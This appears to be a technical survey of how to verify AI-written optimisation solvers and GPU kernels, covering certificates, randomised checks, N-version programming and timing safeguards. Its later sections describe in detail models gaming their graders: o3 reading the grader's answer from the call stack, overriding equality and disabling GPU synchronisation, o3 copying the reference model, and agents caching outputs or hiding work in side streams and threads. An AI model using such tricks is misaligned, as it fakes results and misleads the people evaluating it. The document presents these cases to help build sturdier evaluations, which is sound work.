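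A solver's report doesn't help in such cases, because the solver checks only the constraints in the agent's program. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, found that smaller models often wrote programs that ran and gave solutions the solver reported as feasible, but the programs encoded a different problem from the one in the text. With one model, 21.7% of 300 problems ended in a valid schedule. This rose to 55.3% when the model described each problem in a small scheduling language and a fixed program translated the description for the solver.

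Ma and colleagues' system records which rules its checker covers. If a problem has 20 rules and the checker tests 17, a pass means only that the answer breaks none of those 17. A separate agent, which starts without the first agent's working context, then searches for violations of the rest. The system passed 46 of the 107 tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an operations research benchmark on which missing business rules are a common cause of failure. OpenAI's Codex agent passed 38 with the same model. Ma and colleagues developed their system on these tasks and didn't give both systems equal computing time, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

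A checker can lack rules that a factory needs because the textbook problem doesn't include them. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, point out that a machine may be free while the technician who prepares it is busy, or that an operation may end before an inspector releases its output. A standard job shop checker has no rule for either case, so it can pass a schedule that the factory cannot follow.

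A checker can also contain rules that the problem doesn't. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers that agents wrote from task descriptions, and found that they were worse at accepting valid answers than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejects it analysed came from checkers that rejected every answer to their task. Submitting one answer known to be valid would expose these checkers. The *KAYROS* technical report (2026) describes building a valid set of routes along with each problem in its routing benchmark, so every problem has a known valid answer.

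### Misread files and rounded times

A checker can test every rule and still check the wrong problem if it misreads the input file. The job shop files in JSPLib come in three formats, including one where each line alternates between machines and durations and another that lists all the machines first and then all the durations. On FJSPLib's web page, the format line puts the duration before the machine, but the explanation and example put the machine first. The pair "3 2" could therefore mean three hours on machine 2 or two hours on machine 3.

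If the solver and the checker use the same code to read the problem file, a mistake in that code gives both of them the same wrong problem, and the check won't reveal it. With separate code, a misreading usually makes their results differ, as happened with some solvers and checkers during the development of *FrontierOR*. The file itself can also be wrong. Albrecht and colleagues found that the data distributed for one robot problem duplicated the data for another, and went back to the original source.

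An evaluator can test the code that reads the problem by running a published schedule through the checker and seeing whether the makespan matches the published one. Taillard's lower bounds had a similar purpose. He published the random seeds for his problems instead of the full data, and readers could compute the bound to confirm that they had generated the right problem.

Rounding can decide whether an answer is feasible. *KAYROS* (2026) tests its solver for delivery routes with deadlines on a benchmark that multiplies each distance by ten and drops the decimals, so a scaled distance of 14.14 becomes 14. All 146 published record routes meet their deadlines with these distances, but 11 miss a deadline by 0.94 to 4.8 time units when the decimals are kept. Rounding down removes only 0.4 per leg on average, which adds up to 4.8 over twelve legs, and vehicles on the best routes often arrive just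 in time.

The 146 routes are correct answers to the benchmark, which specifies rounded distances. A delivery company would need to use the unrounded distances, which would make some of the routes unusable.

The checker's arithmetic can also cause errors. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so an operation that starts at 0.1 and lasts 0.2 appears to overlap one that starts at 0.3. A tolerance would prevent this false rejection but could let tiny real overlaps through. Albrecht and colleagues used exact fractions for the robot problems, some of which have half-unit travel times. Grumbach and Görlitz use whole seconds and round durations up, which may lengthen a schedule slightly but doesn't hide an overlap.

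### Valid answers that are poor

A factory can always run its jobs one after another. In the two-job example, this gives a valid schedule with a makespan of 11, which a program can produce without any search. If the evaluator checked only the rules, this program would beat every real solver on speed. A claimed speedup for a scheduling solver therefore has to specify the schedule quality, for example by comparing how long each program takes to reach a given makespan.

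On the 100,000-operation problem, the agents' solver reached a makespan of 533,000 in at most 16.2 seconds on a single core, while the OptalCP run that found 533,080 lasted three hours. Dividing the two times gives a ratio of about 670×, but this may overstate the speedup because OptalCP may have found its best schedule much earlier in the run. The two programs also ran on different processors.

Albrecht and colleagues' equal-time comparison is more reliable. They gave each solver 30 minutes and 16 cores on the same workstation, on all ten problems of this size. The agents' solver ended 0% to 1.6% above the lower bound, CP Optimizer 2.6% to 5.3%, and the commercial solver Hexaly 2.4% to 4.2%.

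In a later session, an agent noticed small idle gaps in the record schedule, which had a makespan of 525,515. By starting every operation as early as possible without changing the order on any machine, the agent reduced the makespan to 525,389. The earlier schedule had correctly passed the checker, because the rules allow idle time.

No schedule can have a makespan below the lower bound of 522,298, so the new schedule, at 525,389, is at most 0.6% longer than the best possible one. On four of the other problems in the family, the agents' schedules eventually reached the lower bound, which proves them optimal. Where a gap remains, the evaluator needs a better bound or another solver to find out whether a shorter schedule exists.

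## Solving the problem again and checking certificates of optimality

Checking an answer against the problem's rules can't show that the answer is optimal. It also can't confirm a program's report that a problem has no solution, because there is no answer to check. In both cases the evaluator has to solve the problem again or ask for a proof.

Valid answers are often not optimal. In *AlgoWorlds*, agents used tools to collect the details of routing, assignment and other planning problems, then submitted one decision. Claude Opus 4.8's decisions followed all the rules in 96% of runs but were optimal in only 39%. In one transit problem, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered all the information it needed and chose a route with less travel time than the optimal one, but high transfer costs made its total 63% higher.

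### A small linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, under constraints that are also weighted sums. Suppose an agent has sped up a linear programming solver, and the evaluator tries it on this problem:

maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0

The fast solver returns x = 2 and y = 4/3. This satisfies every constraint, since x + y is 3.33, x + 3y is exactly 6 and x is below 3. Its value is 6 + 2.67 = 8.67. A trusted solver returns x = 3 and y = 1, which is also valid and has a value of 11. So the fast solver's answer is not optimal, and part of the solver's speedup may come from stopping early.

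The second answer proves that 8.67 is not the maximum, but it doesn't prove that 11 is. For that, the evaluator can double the first constraint and add the third:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 · 4 + 3

3x + 2y ≤ 11

Every valid answer satisfies both constraints, so none can exceed 11. The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 on the three constraints are a certificate, extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer without solving the problem again. The evaluator checks that no multiplier is negative, that the combined left side has coefficients of at least 3 on x and 2 on y, and that the combined right side equals the claimed value.

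Other multipliers can give weaker bounds. Tripling the first constraint gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, so 3x + 2y cannot exceed 12, but this doesn't prove that 11 is the maximum. Finding the multipliers with the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. According to the duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimal answer, some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to that answer's value. Many solvers compute these multipliers anyway. Several sets may give this bound (0, 2/3 and 7/3 also give 11 here), so the evaluator should test the certificate instead of comparing it with a reference.

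Multipliers can also prove that no valid answer exists. If the problem also required 3x + 2y ≥ 12, the multipliers 2 and 1 would show that this contradicts the other constraints. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for every set of linear constraints with no solution.

An evaluator who has only the answer can look for a better one nearby. *VaLiPro* (Sokolinsky and Sokolinskaya, 2021) places test points on a small sphere around the submitted answer and rejects it if any valid point has a higher value. A non-optimal answer to a linear program always has better valid answers close by, but these can fall between the test points. The number of points also grows very quickly with the number of variables. For a problem with 19 variables and 58 constraints, the paper's formula gives about 172 billion points, and the check took 17 minutes on one worker node. If the evaluator also had a certificate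 of optimality with one multiplier for each of the 58 constraints, checking it would take roughly 1,100 multiplications.

### Programs that prove their answers

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that programs for complex tasks should always output a certificate, or witness. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer correct.

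Their first example is a program that tests whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible if the number of lines is odd. In a triangle, for example, the third point would have both a red neighbour and a green one.

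The program finds this loop with little extra work. It colours one point, gives each neighbour the opposite colour, and records which point each colour came from. If two joined points end up with the same colour, it follows both trails back to the start. The two trails and the line between the points make an odd loop. The user only needs to know that this loop rules out a colouring, not that every non-bipartite graph contains one.

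A certifying program can be arbitrarily complicated, because the checker tests only the answer it gave. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths and maximum flows. They prove that a programmer could add witnesses to any deterministic program without slowing it by more than a constant factor. However, the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, and someone evaluating an agent's code rarely has one.

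If the check fails, either the answer or the witness may be wrong, so the evaluator can reject a correct answer because its witness is faulty. Witnesses also take time to compute. If the evaluator requires one from the candidate, the baseline should produce one too, or the comparison will understate the speedup.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

For some problems the evaluator can test an answer quickly without any certificate. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only n². Freivalds's test, published in 1977, uses this difference to check a claim that AB = C. The evaluator draws a column r of random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the product with Cr.

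Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a candidate returns 51 instead of 50. Each of the four possible columns is equally likely:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

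*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof that a wrong product passes a trial at most half the time. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row j and column k. With every other number in r fixed, changing the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of (AB − C)r by a non-zero amount. That entry is therefore non-zero for at least one of the two equally likely values, which reveals the error. A wrong product passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in 1,050,000.

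Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, so 20 trials take 60n² multiplications. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, that is 1.5% of the n³ needed to recompute the product. The time saved can be smaller, because GPUs handle single columns inefficiently. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that running the trials one by one took 2 to 29 times as long as the matrix multiplication for small matrices, and 3% to 12% as long for matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 and above. Putting the random columns side by side in one narrow matrix removes most of this overhead.

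The candidate has to commit to C before the evaluator draws r, because a program given r in advance would only need a matrix that gives the right product with r. Fixed checks have the same weakness. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) describes an older scheme that compares row and column sums. In its example, the correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Swapping the columns gives (6, 5) and (6, 7), which leaves all the sums unchanged, so the scheme misses the error. Freivalds's test catches it when r is either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

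The test also works for products of more than two matrices. For example, AlgoTune's check on a matrix factorisation could use it to confirm that the factors reproduce the original matrix, without multiplying the factors together.

### What rounding changes

With floating-point numbers, rounding usually makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is correct. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests either allowing a small tolerance or doing the original multiplication in modular arithmetic, which keeps only remainders after division by a large prime and never rounds. Modular arithmetic would change the task for most kernels, so an evaluator of speedups will usually need the tolerance.

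*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the largest difference seen in correct runs. In one test the tolerance was 0.000606, and a corrupted product produced a difference of 0.00201, so the check rejected it. Like Sarkar's fitted tolerances, this one depends on the runs used to set it.

Rounding can also cause the check to miss a small error. Each number in Cr is a sum of many entries from one row of C, so the tolerance has to cover the rounding errors of all of them. If one entry among thousands is slightly wrong, its error may be smaller than that tolerance. Comparing entries one by one would be more sensitive, but it needs a full reference product.

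Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In exact arithmetic, a single trial detects any wrong product with probability 1. With rounding, the chance of missing an error depends on its size. Their formula implies that a trial misses a single wrong entry 68% of the time if its error equals the tolerance, 8% if the error is 10 times as large, and 0.08% if it is 1,000 times as large. A trial with zeros and ones would miss even the largest of these errors half the time, so bell-curve numbers need fewer trials to catch large errors.

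### Running the program again on related inputs

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a broader method called program checking, which works on programs that return no certificate. The checker runs the program again on inputs related to the original one and tests whether the answers are consistent.

Suppose a program reports that two networks, G and H, have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of G's points turns it into H. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that can prove this for every such pair. But the checker can pick G or H at random, shuffle its labels, and ask the program whether the shuffled network has the same structure as G. A correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G.

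If G and H actually have the same structure, the shuffled network contains no clue about which one the checker picked. The program can then only guess, and it will be right half the time on average, so 20 rounds again leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

This guarantee applies only to the input at hand. A grant abstract on Grantome contrasts it with formal verification, which proves before the program runs that the program will be correct on every input.

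### When the trusted solver is wrong

Most optimisation solvers use floating-point numbers and allow tiny violations of the constraints, which can produce a false optimum. Suppose a factory must pay to switch on a machine before it can make up to 1,000,000 units. The usual constraint is x ≤ 1,000,000 · b, where x is the number of units made and b is 1 if the machine is on and 0 if it is off.

A solver that accepts any b within 0.00001 of a whole number can set b to 0.000005. Its plan then makes five units with the machine off and includes almost none of the switching cost. If the evaluator took that plan's cost as the optimum, a correct candidate that includes the full switching cost would look too expensive.

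Rounding b to 0 and checking the constraints again exposes this error, because x then has to be 0. But checking the constraints doesn't help if the solver misses a better answer or wrongly reports that no answer exists.

Exact solvers avoid rounding by storing numbers as fractions. They can be very slow, so many start from a floating-point answer. Sokolinsky and Sokolinskaya describe several approaches. One system repairs an answer in exact arithmetic, but fails if the answer is too far from the optimum. Another raises the precision by about 50% at a time until it finds an exact answer that satisfies the conditions for optimality. An extension of the solver SoPlex refines its answer by solving a series of closely related problems at limited precision.

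When the variables have to be whole numbers, one set of multipliers is often not enough to prove that an answer is optimal. Suppose the third constraint in the earlier example were x ≤ 2.5, and x and y had to be whole numbers. The best answer would be (2, 1), with a value of 8, but the best bound from multipliers alone is 9.83. A certificate can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 3, it violates x ≤ 2.5. If x is at most 2, then adding 2/3 of the second constraint to 7/3 of x ≤ 2 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 8.67. The value has to be a whole number, so it cannot exceed 8.

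Integer programming solvers commonly search by splitting the problem into cases like this. If a solver records the cases and the multipliers for each, a simple program can check the record in exact arithmetic. A hard problem may have millions of cases, so this certificate can be huge.

### Fifteen million decisions, made twice

Shavit (2026), in *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap*, studied the problem of assigning jobs of size 1 or 2 to machines so that the busiest machine has as little work as possible, when each job can run on at most two of the machines. A linear program that lets jobs split between machines gives a lower bound on the busiest machine's load. Researchers already knew that the true optimum is at most 1.5 times this bound, and Shavit looked for the smallest example that reaches 1.5. This required showing that certain examples do not exist.

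The example has four machines at the corners of a square. Each side is a job of size 1 and each diagonal is a job of size 2, and either machine at the ends of a line can run its job. The two diagonal jobs always go to neighbouring corners, and the side job between those corners raises one machine's load to 3. If jobs can be split between machines, every machine can have a load of 2.

Anyone can check that example by hand, but ruling out all examples with five or fewer jobs took an exhaustive computer search. For each possible example, a solver determined whether the linear program had a solution at a particular load. Another program could check any solution it found, but the solver gave no proof when it reported that none existed, so a mistake there would remove an example from the results unnoticed.

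Shavit therefore made every decision twice, first in floating point and then with a separately written exact solver. Across all the searches, which also counted larger examples, the two solvers agreed on all 15,755,215 decisions. The exact pass took about four times as long, 10.3 hours instead of 2.6 for the eight-job searches. Farkas multipliers could greatly reduce the computation needed to confirm the negative decisions, but Shavit has not implemented this.

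The two passes were not fully independent because they used the same code to list the sets of jobs a machine could take, compute the true optimum and decide which cases to skip. A mistake in that code could make both passes miss the same example. Shavit compared the listing code with a simpler program on 5,000 random cases and found no differences. Shavit also accepted the search's negative results only after it had rediscovered known examples.

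Another program, which shared no code with the first two, repeated the six-job search on four, five and six machines and found the same examples. But no independent calculation of the true optimum covers the whole search. Shavit says adding one is the remaining improvement that would take the least effort. During development, cross-checks exposed one bug in the code that listed the examples and another in the code that counted them.

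### Programs that fail together

AlgoWorlds solved each of its 120 hidden problems again with different code and a second exact algorithm, which worked in a different direction or represented the problem differently. In one matching task, for example, the first algorithm built the answer from the front and the second from the back. Both algorithms gave the same best decision and value in every case, and both showed that no other decision was equally good. This makes a shared coding mistake less likely, but both programs follow the same definition of the problem, so an error in that definition would affect both.

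*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic evidence on shared mistakes. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Every version was right on more than 99% of the million, and six never failed.

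Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California, Irvine failed on every one of those inputs. If those two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

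Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They don't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

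A comparison would catch some of the shared failures. Each test had 241 results, and a version failed if any of them was wrong, so two versions could fail the same test in different ways. Comparing all 241 results would expose those cases. If an evaluator compared only the final launch decision, two wrong decisions would always match, because there are only two possible answers.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

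Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs of failing programs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different tools or languages helped little, since the failures still matched exactly in 87 of the 158 pairs that used different tools and 81 of the 146 pairs that used different languages.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. If the given radius were 6, these programs would all return the same wrong answer, that the points do not fit.

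Agreement between imperfect programs is still useful. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. Some of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The vote could not remove errors that two of the three programs shared.

A re-solve can also repeat the candidate's errors if the two share code. Programs by different authors may call the same numerical library or optimisation solver, so a bug there can affect both. Shared code for reading the problem file can cause the same problem, as it can with schedule checkers. If the same AI model writes the candidate and the re-solve, it may misread the same sentence both times. The results of Ron and colleagues suggest that switching models only partly solves this.

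A certificate avoids some of these problems because its validity doesn't depend on who found it. But it proves only that the answer is best for the constraints the checker uses. In the earlier linear program, if the code that reads the file dropped x ≤ 3, the best answer would become (4, 0) with a value of 12, and a multiplier of 3 on the first constraint would prove it. The evaluator should therefore check certificates against the original problem, using code that neither solver uses.

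## Making sure the timed run did the work that was checked

A correct output and a short running time prove a speedup only if they come from the same computation, and evaluators often don't ensure this. A typical evaluator calls the candidate once and compares its output with the reference, then times a hundred more calls and discards their outputs. A candidate that does the work on the first call and skips it on the rest passes the check and gets an excellent time.

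*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark of kernels for Huawei's AI chips, therefore gives credit only if the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the candidate's own kernel. Earlier sections covered output validation. Attribution can fail in several ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

### Answers within the candidate's reach

A kernel can return the right answer without computing anything if the answer is already in memory. Suppose the evaluator runs the reference, saves a copy of its output elsewhere and frees the GPU memory that held the original. PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse without erasing it. The candidate kernel then allocates an uninitialized block of the same size, gets the one that still holds the reference's answer, and returns it. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab lists such kernels among the common reward hacks on KernelBench.

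This can also happen by accident, because a kernel that fails silently leaves its output block untouched too. To guard against it, the evaluator runs the candidate before the reference, or fills the free memory with NaNs before each call, so that an unwritten output is visibly wrong.

Some agents search for the grader's answer instead of computing their own. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel for running totals. The grader computed the correct answer first and then called o3's function. While a Python function runs, it can inspect the functions that called it, including their variables. o3's code searched those variables, found the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Like GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, it had a working fallback for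 when the shortcut wasn't available.

In another run, o3 returned an object that compares as equal to anything. The grader checked the output against the reference using PyTorch's comparison, which o3 had overridden, so the output passed.

If the evaluator had computed the reference answer after the candidate finished, the candidate could not have found it, but it could still have falsified the comparison or disabled the clock. To prevent that, the evaluator needs to run the candidate in a separate process, a running program with its own memory. The candidate's process receives an input and returns plain numbers, while the reference, the comparison and the clock stay in a process the candidate cannot modify. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy programs this way.

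Separation adds the time it takes to send a request from one process to another. This delay hardly matters in *RealisticTritonBench*, which times whole responses from a language model, but it could be much longer than the run time of a kernel that takes a few microseconds. For short kernels, the evaluator can time a long batch of calls with one request.

### Copying the trained model

The same problem arises when the answer is a file. RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, includes one that asks an agent to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model and scores it on the script's running time. The result counts only if the absolute differences between the trained model's weights and those of a reference model add up to less than 5.3. An agent can meet that condition by skipping the training and copying the reference model into the output folder.

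METR found that o3 eventually cheated in every run of this task. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

A later reproduction on a port of the task got a similar result, with a language model judging all 10 of o3's runs to be cheating. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model didn't help. Warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to 3 in 10. These are small samples, and the judge had been tried on only a few known examples, but even with the best prompt, o3 cheated too often for an evaluator to rely on the prompt.

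Removing the file would be more reliable. After the agent submits its script, the evaluator can choose new training data and train a reference model on it somewhere the script cannot reach, so the script has no finished model to copy. This takes one more slow training run for each set of data, though the evaluator can use the same reference model to grade many agents.

### Sakana AI's correction

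A memory exploit led to the best-known retraction in this field. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write GPU kernels and an evolutionary search builds on the fastest ones that pass the check. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34× over PyTorch across KernelBench's 250 tasks and speedups of up to 381× on individual operations.

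People outside the company then tested the kernels and could not confirm the claimed speedups. In a correction quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the evaluation code more robust, and promised revised results.

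The company had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run, but finding that case evidently didn't fix the problem.

Sakana said the memory exploit occurred in a small percentage of cases. Even a rare exploit can account for many of the largest speedups, though it affects the median much less. This is because the search keeps whichever kernel runs fastest, and a kernel that skips the work will run faster than any kernel that does the same task properly.

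Later in the year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduced a sturdier benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states, and times it in more than one way. They also ran their new system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed.

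Most of the excluded tasks had inefficient baselines or outputs that barely changed with the input, so the drop doesn't measure the memory exploit. For example, one kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch. It did the work, and it was faster because the PyTorch version also multiplied by all the zeros off the diagonal.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own results with Sakana's published kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, a review starts with Sakana's fastest kernel marked correct. If that kernel games the test or only calls PyTorch, the review rejects it and moves on to the next fastest.

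### Results kept from an earlier call

A program can also do the work once and reuse the result. On one simple loop in HPCAgent-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that recorded the memory address of its input and a few of the numbers there. If both matched an earlier call, it returned the stored answer. Budanaz and colleagues measured a speedup of 5,309× when every timed call used the same input. With fresh inputs the speedup was 20×, so the program was a real improvement, but reusing stored answers had greatly inflated the first figure.

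*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The test reused the same input addresses on every repetition, and the agents cached outputs by address. Reported speedups on one operation sometimes exceeded 1,000×. The final kernel for that operation, written under rules that banned this caching, was 92.68 times faster than PyTorch.

Storing results is ordinary engineering when the same requests come back. The speedup then depends on how often they do. If a fraction h of calls finds a stored answer, the average time is

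h · t_warm + (1 − h) · t_cold

where t_warm is the time with a stored answer and t_cold the time without one. Suppose the baseline and the candidate both need 2 milliseconds to compute an answer, and the candidate needs 0.01 milliseconds to look one up. If nine calls in ten repeat an earlier input, the average is 0.209 milliseconds and the speedup 9.6×. If half of them do, it is 2×, and if none do, there is no speedup. A test that repeats one input has h close to 1 and reports nearly 200×. Luo and colleagues require agents to report the cold and warm times separately when a program has a legitimate store, which lets users apply their own value of h.

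To stop a program from passing by reusing a stored answer, the evaluator uses a new input for each timed repetition and checks the outputs of the timed calls. Budanaz and colleagues cycle through several random inputs, generated from secret seeds for the final grade, so an answer left over from the previous call is wrong. If the cycle is short, a program could store an answer for each input and reuse it when that input comes up again, so it is safer never to repeat an input.

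The evaluator can expose the cheat by overwriting the old input in place, because a store indexed only by address will then return the old answer, which the check rejects. Putting the new input at a new address only removes the cheat's benefit, since the store has no answer saved there and the program has to do the work. Some programs also sample a few of the input's numbers before reusing an answer. To catch one, the evaluator can change a single number somewhere in a large input, which the sample will probably miss, by enough to put the old answer outside the tolerance.

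Checking a random selection of the timed outputs is usually enough, and it avoids running a slow reference on every one. If the evaluator reports the median of 100 timed calls, a candidate has to cheat on at least half of them to lower the median much. Suppose the evaluator saves all the outputs and later checks seven chosen at random. The chance that none of the seven comes from a call where the candidate cheated is then below 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. This works only if the candidate cannot predict which calls the evaluator will check.

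### Clocks that stop too early

When a program starts a GPU kernel, the CPU only puts the job in a queue and carries on. If the evaluator stops the clock at that point, it measures only how long queuing took. A kernel that needs 2 milliseconds may seem to take 0.01 milliseconds. The output check still passes, because it happens later and has to wait for the GPU. To avoid this timing error, the evaluator synchronises (makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished) both before starting the clock and before stopping it.

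The evaluator needs to synchronise with the whole GPU, because a GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. Many evaluators place a start mark and an end mark in the default stream and measure the time between them. If the candidate sends its work to a second stream, the default stream is empty between the marks, so the end mark is recorded almost immediately.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports seeing agents do this, and disables multiple streams. This works, but it also rules out programs that use several streams for good reasons. Waiting for the whole device to finish times those programs fairly and still catches the trick.

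Waiting for the device to finish can also miss work that hasn't reached it yet. *SOL-ExecBench* describes programs that start a second CPU thread, which can do the work after the main function has returned. Other programs it describes return a placeholder and compute the real values only when the checker reads them. The benchmark therefore monitors the number of active threads and requires the output to be an ordinary, fully computed tensor when the function returns.

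With these guards in place, one timed repetition goes like this:

1. The evaluator loads the candidate in a process that contains no reference, checker or stored answers.
2. It generates a new input and fills the free memory with NaNs.
3. It waits until the whole device is idle and starts the clock.
4. It calls the candidate, waits until the whole device is idle again and stops the clock.
5. It immediately copies the output to memory that the candidate cannot write to.
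6. After the last repetition, it computes the reference answers in another process and compares them with the saved outputs.

Without the copy in step 5, a hidden thread could fill in the output between the end of the timing and the comparison. Steps 2 and 5 happen while the clock is stopped, so they don't add to the measured time. The evaluator has to time the baseline the same way, because some steps, such as using a new address each time, can slow any program a little. The next section covers how much the times vary between repetitions.

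### Work done on other hardware

A program can pass all six steps and still not support the claim. HPCAgent-Bench has tasks that ask for faster CPU code. When Budanaz and colleagues left the GPU visible during these tasks, two C programs loaded the GPU's software library at run time, extracted GPU machine code hidden inside themselves and ran it on the input. They didn't have to copy the data, because the CPU and GPU share memory on the processor used, AMD's MI300A.

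The outputs and times were correct, and a user with the same chip would get the speedup. But the speedup compares a GPU with a CPU, so it is weak evidence about the CPU code the task asked for. A check on device use flagged both programs. The test environment normally prevents this problem by exposing only the device that the task names. An evaluator should also limit processor cores and network access, since a program could use idle cores or send the work to another machine.

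### New code that never runs

Sometimes an agent writes a new kernel but the program doesn't use it. The Stanford lab's list includes programs that define a GPU kernel but call PyTorch or a simpler version instead. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports several variants that appeared while training a model to write kernels. Some programs ran the new kernel and ignored its result. Others called PyTorch's own function, then passed the output through a kernel that only copied it.

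If PyTorch does the work, the measured time is real and the speedup can be too, though against a sensible baseline it will usually be about 1×. A user who wants a faster program has lost little, but an evaluator who counts the result as evidence that the model can write kernels is crediting the model with PyTorch's code.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program's output depends on its new kernel. The benchmark requires kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The evaluator runs the program normally and saves its output, then replaces the Triton kernel with a function that does nothing and runs the program again. If the two outputs are identical, the evaluator marks the program as cheating.

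Memory must be cleared before the second run, in which the program's kernel is switched off. Otherwise, a legitimate program could be allocated a freed block that still holds the first run's answer and return it, and the evaluator would wrongly reject the program.

The replay shows that a kernel contributes to the output, but not that it does the main computation. A kernel that only copies PyTorch's result would pass, because switching it off leaves the output block unfilled. Zang and colleagues use two further checks. One scans the source code for forbidden library calls. The other confirms that a Triton kernel appears in a record of what the GPU ran, but it works only on NVIDIA hardware. Together the three checks stopped 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. The evaluator could also time the replay. If the program takes almost as long with its kernel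 switched off, something else is doing the main computation.

### What the hardware allows

Every guard so far depends on someone having thought of the trick. A physical limit doesn't. If a correct program has to do at least F arithmetic operations and move at least M bytes to or from memory, and the processor can do at most P operations and move at most B bytes per second, the running time is at least

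max(F/P, M/B)

A kernel that reads 4 gigabytes and writes another 4 gigabytes needs at least 2 milliseconds on a GPU that moves 4 terabytes a second. If the measured time is 0.1 milliseconds, the data would have had to move at 80 terabytes a second, twenty times the maximum, so the result is false even if the output passed every test. The same limit caps the speedup, so if the baseline takes 2.4 milliseconds, no correct replacement can be more than 1.2 times as fast.

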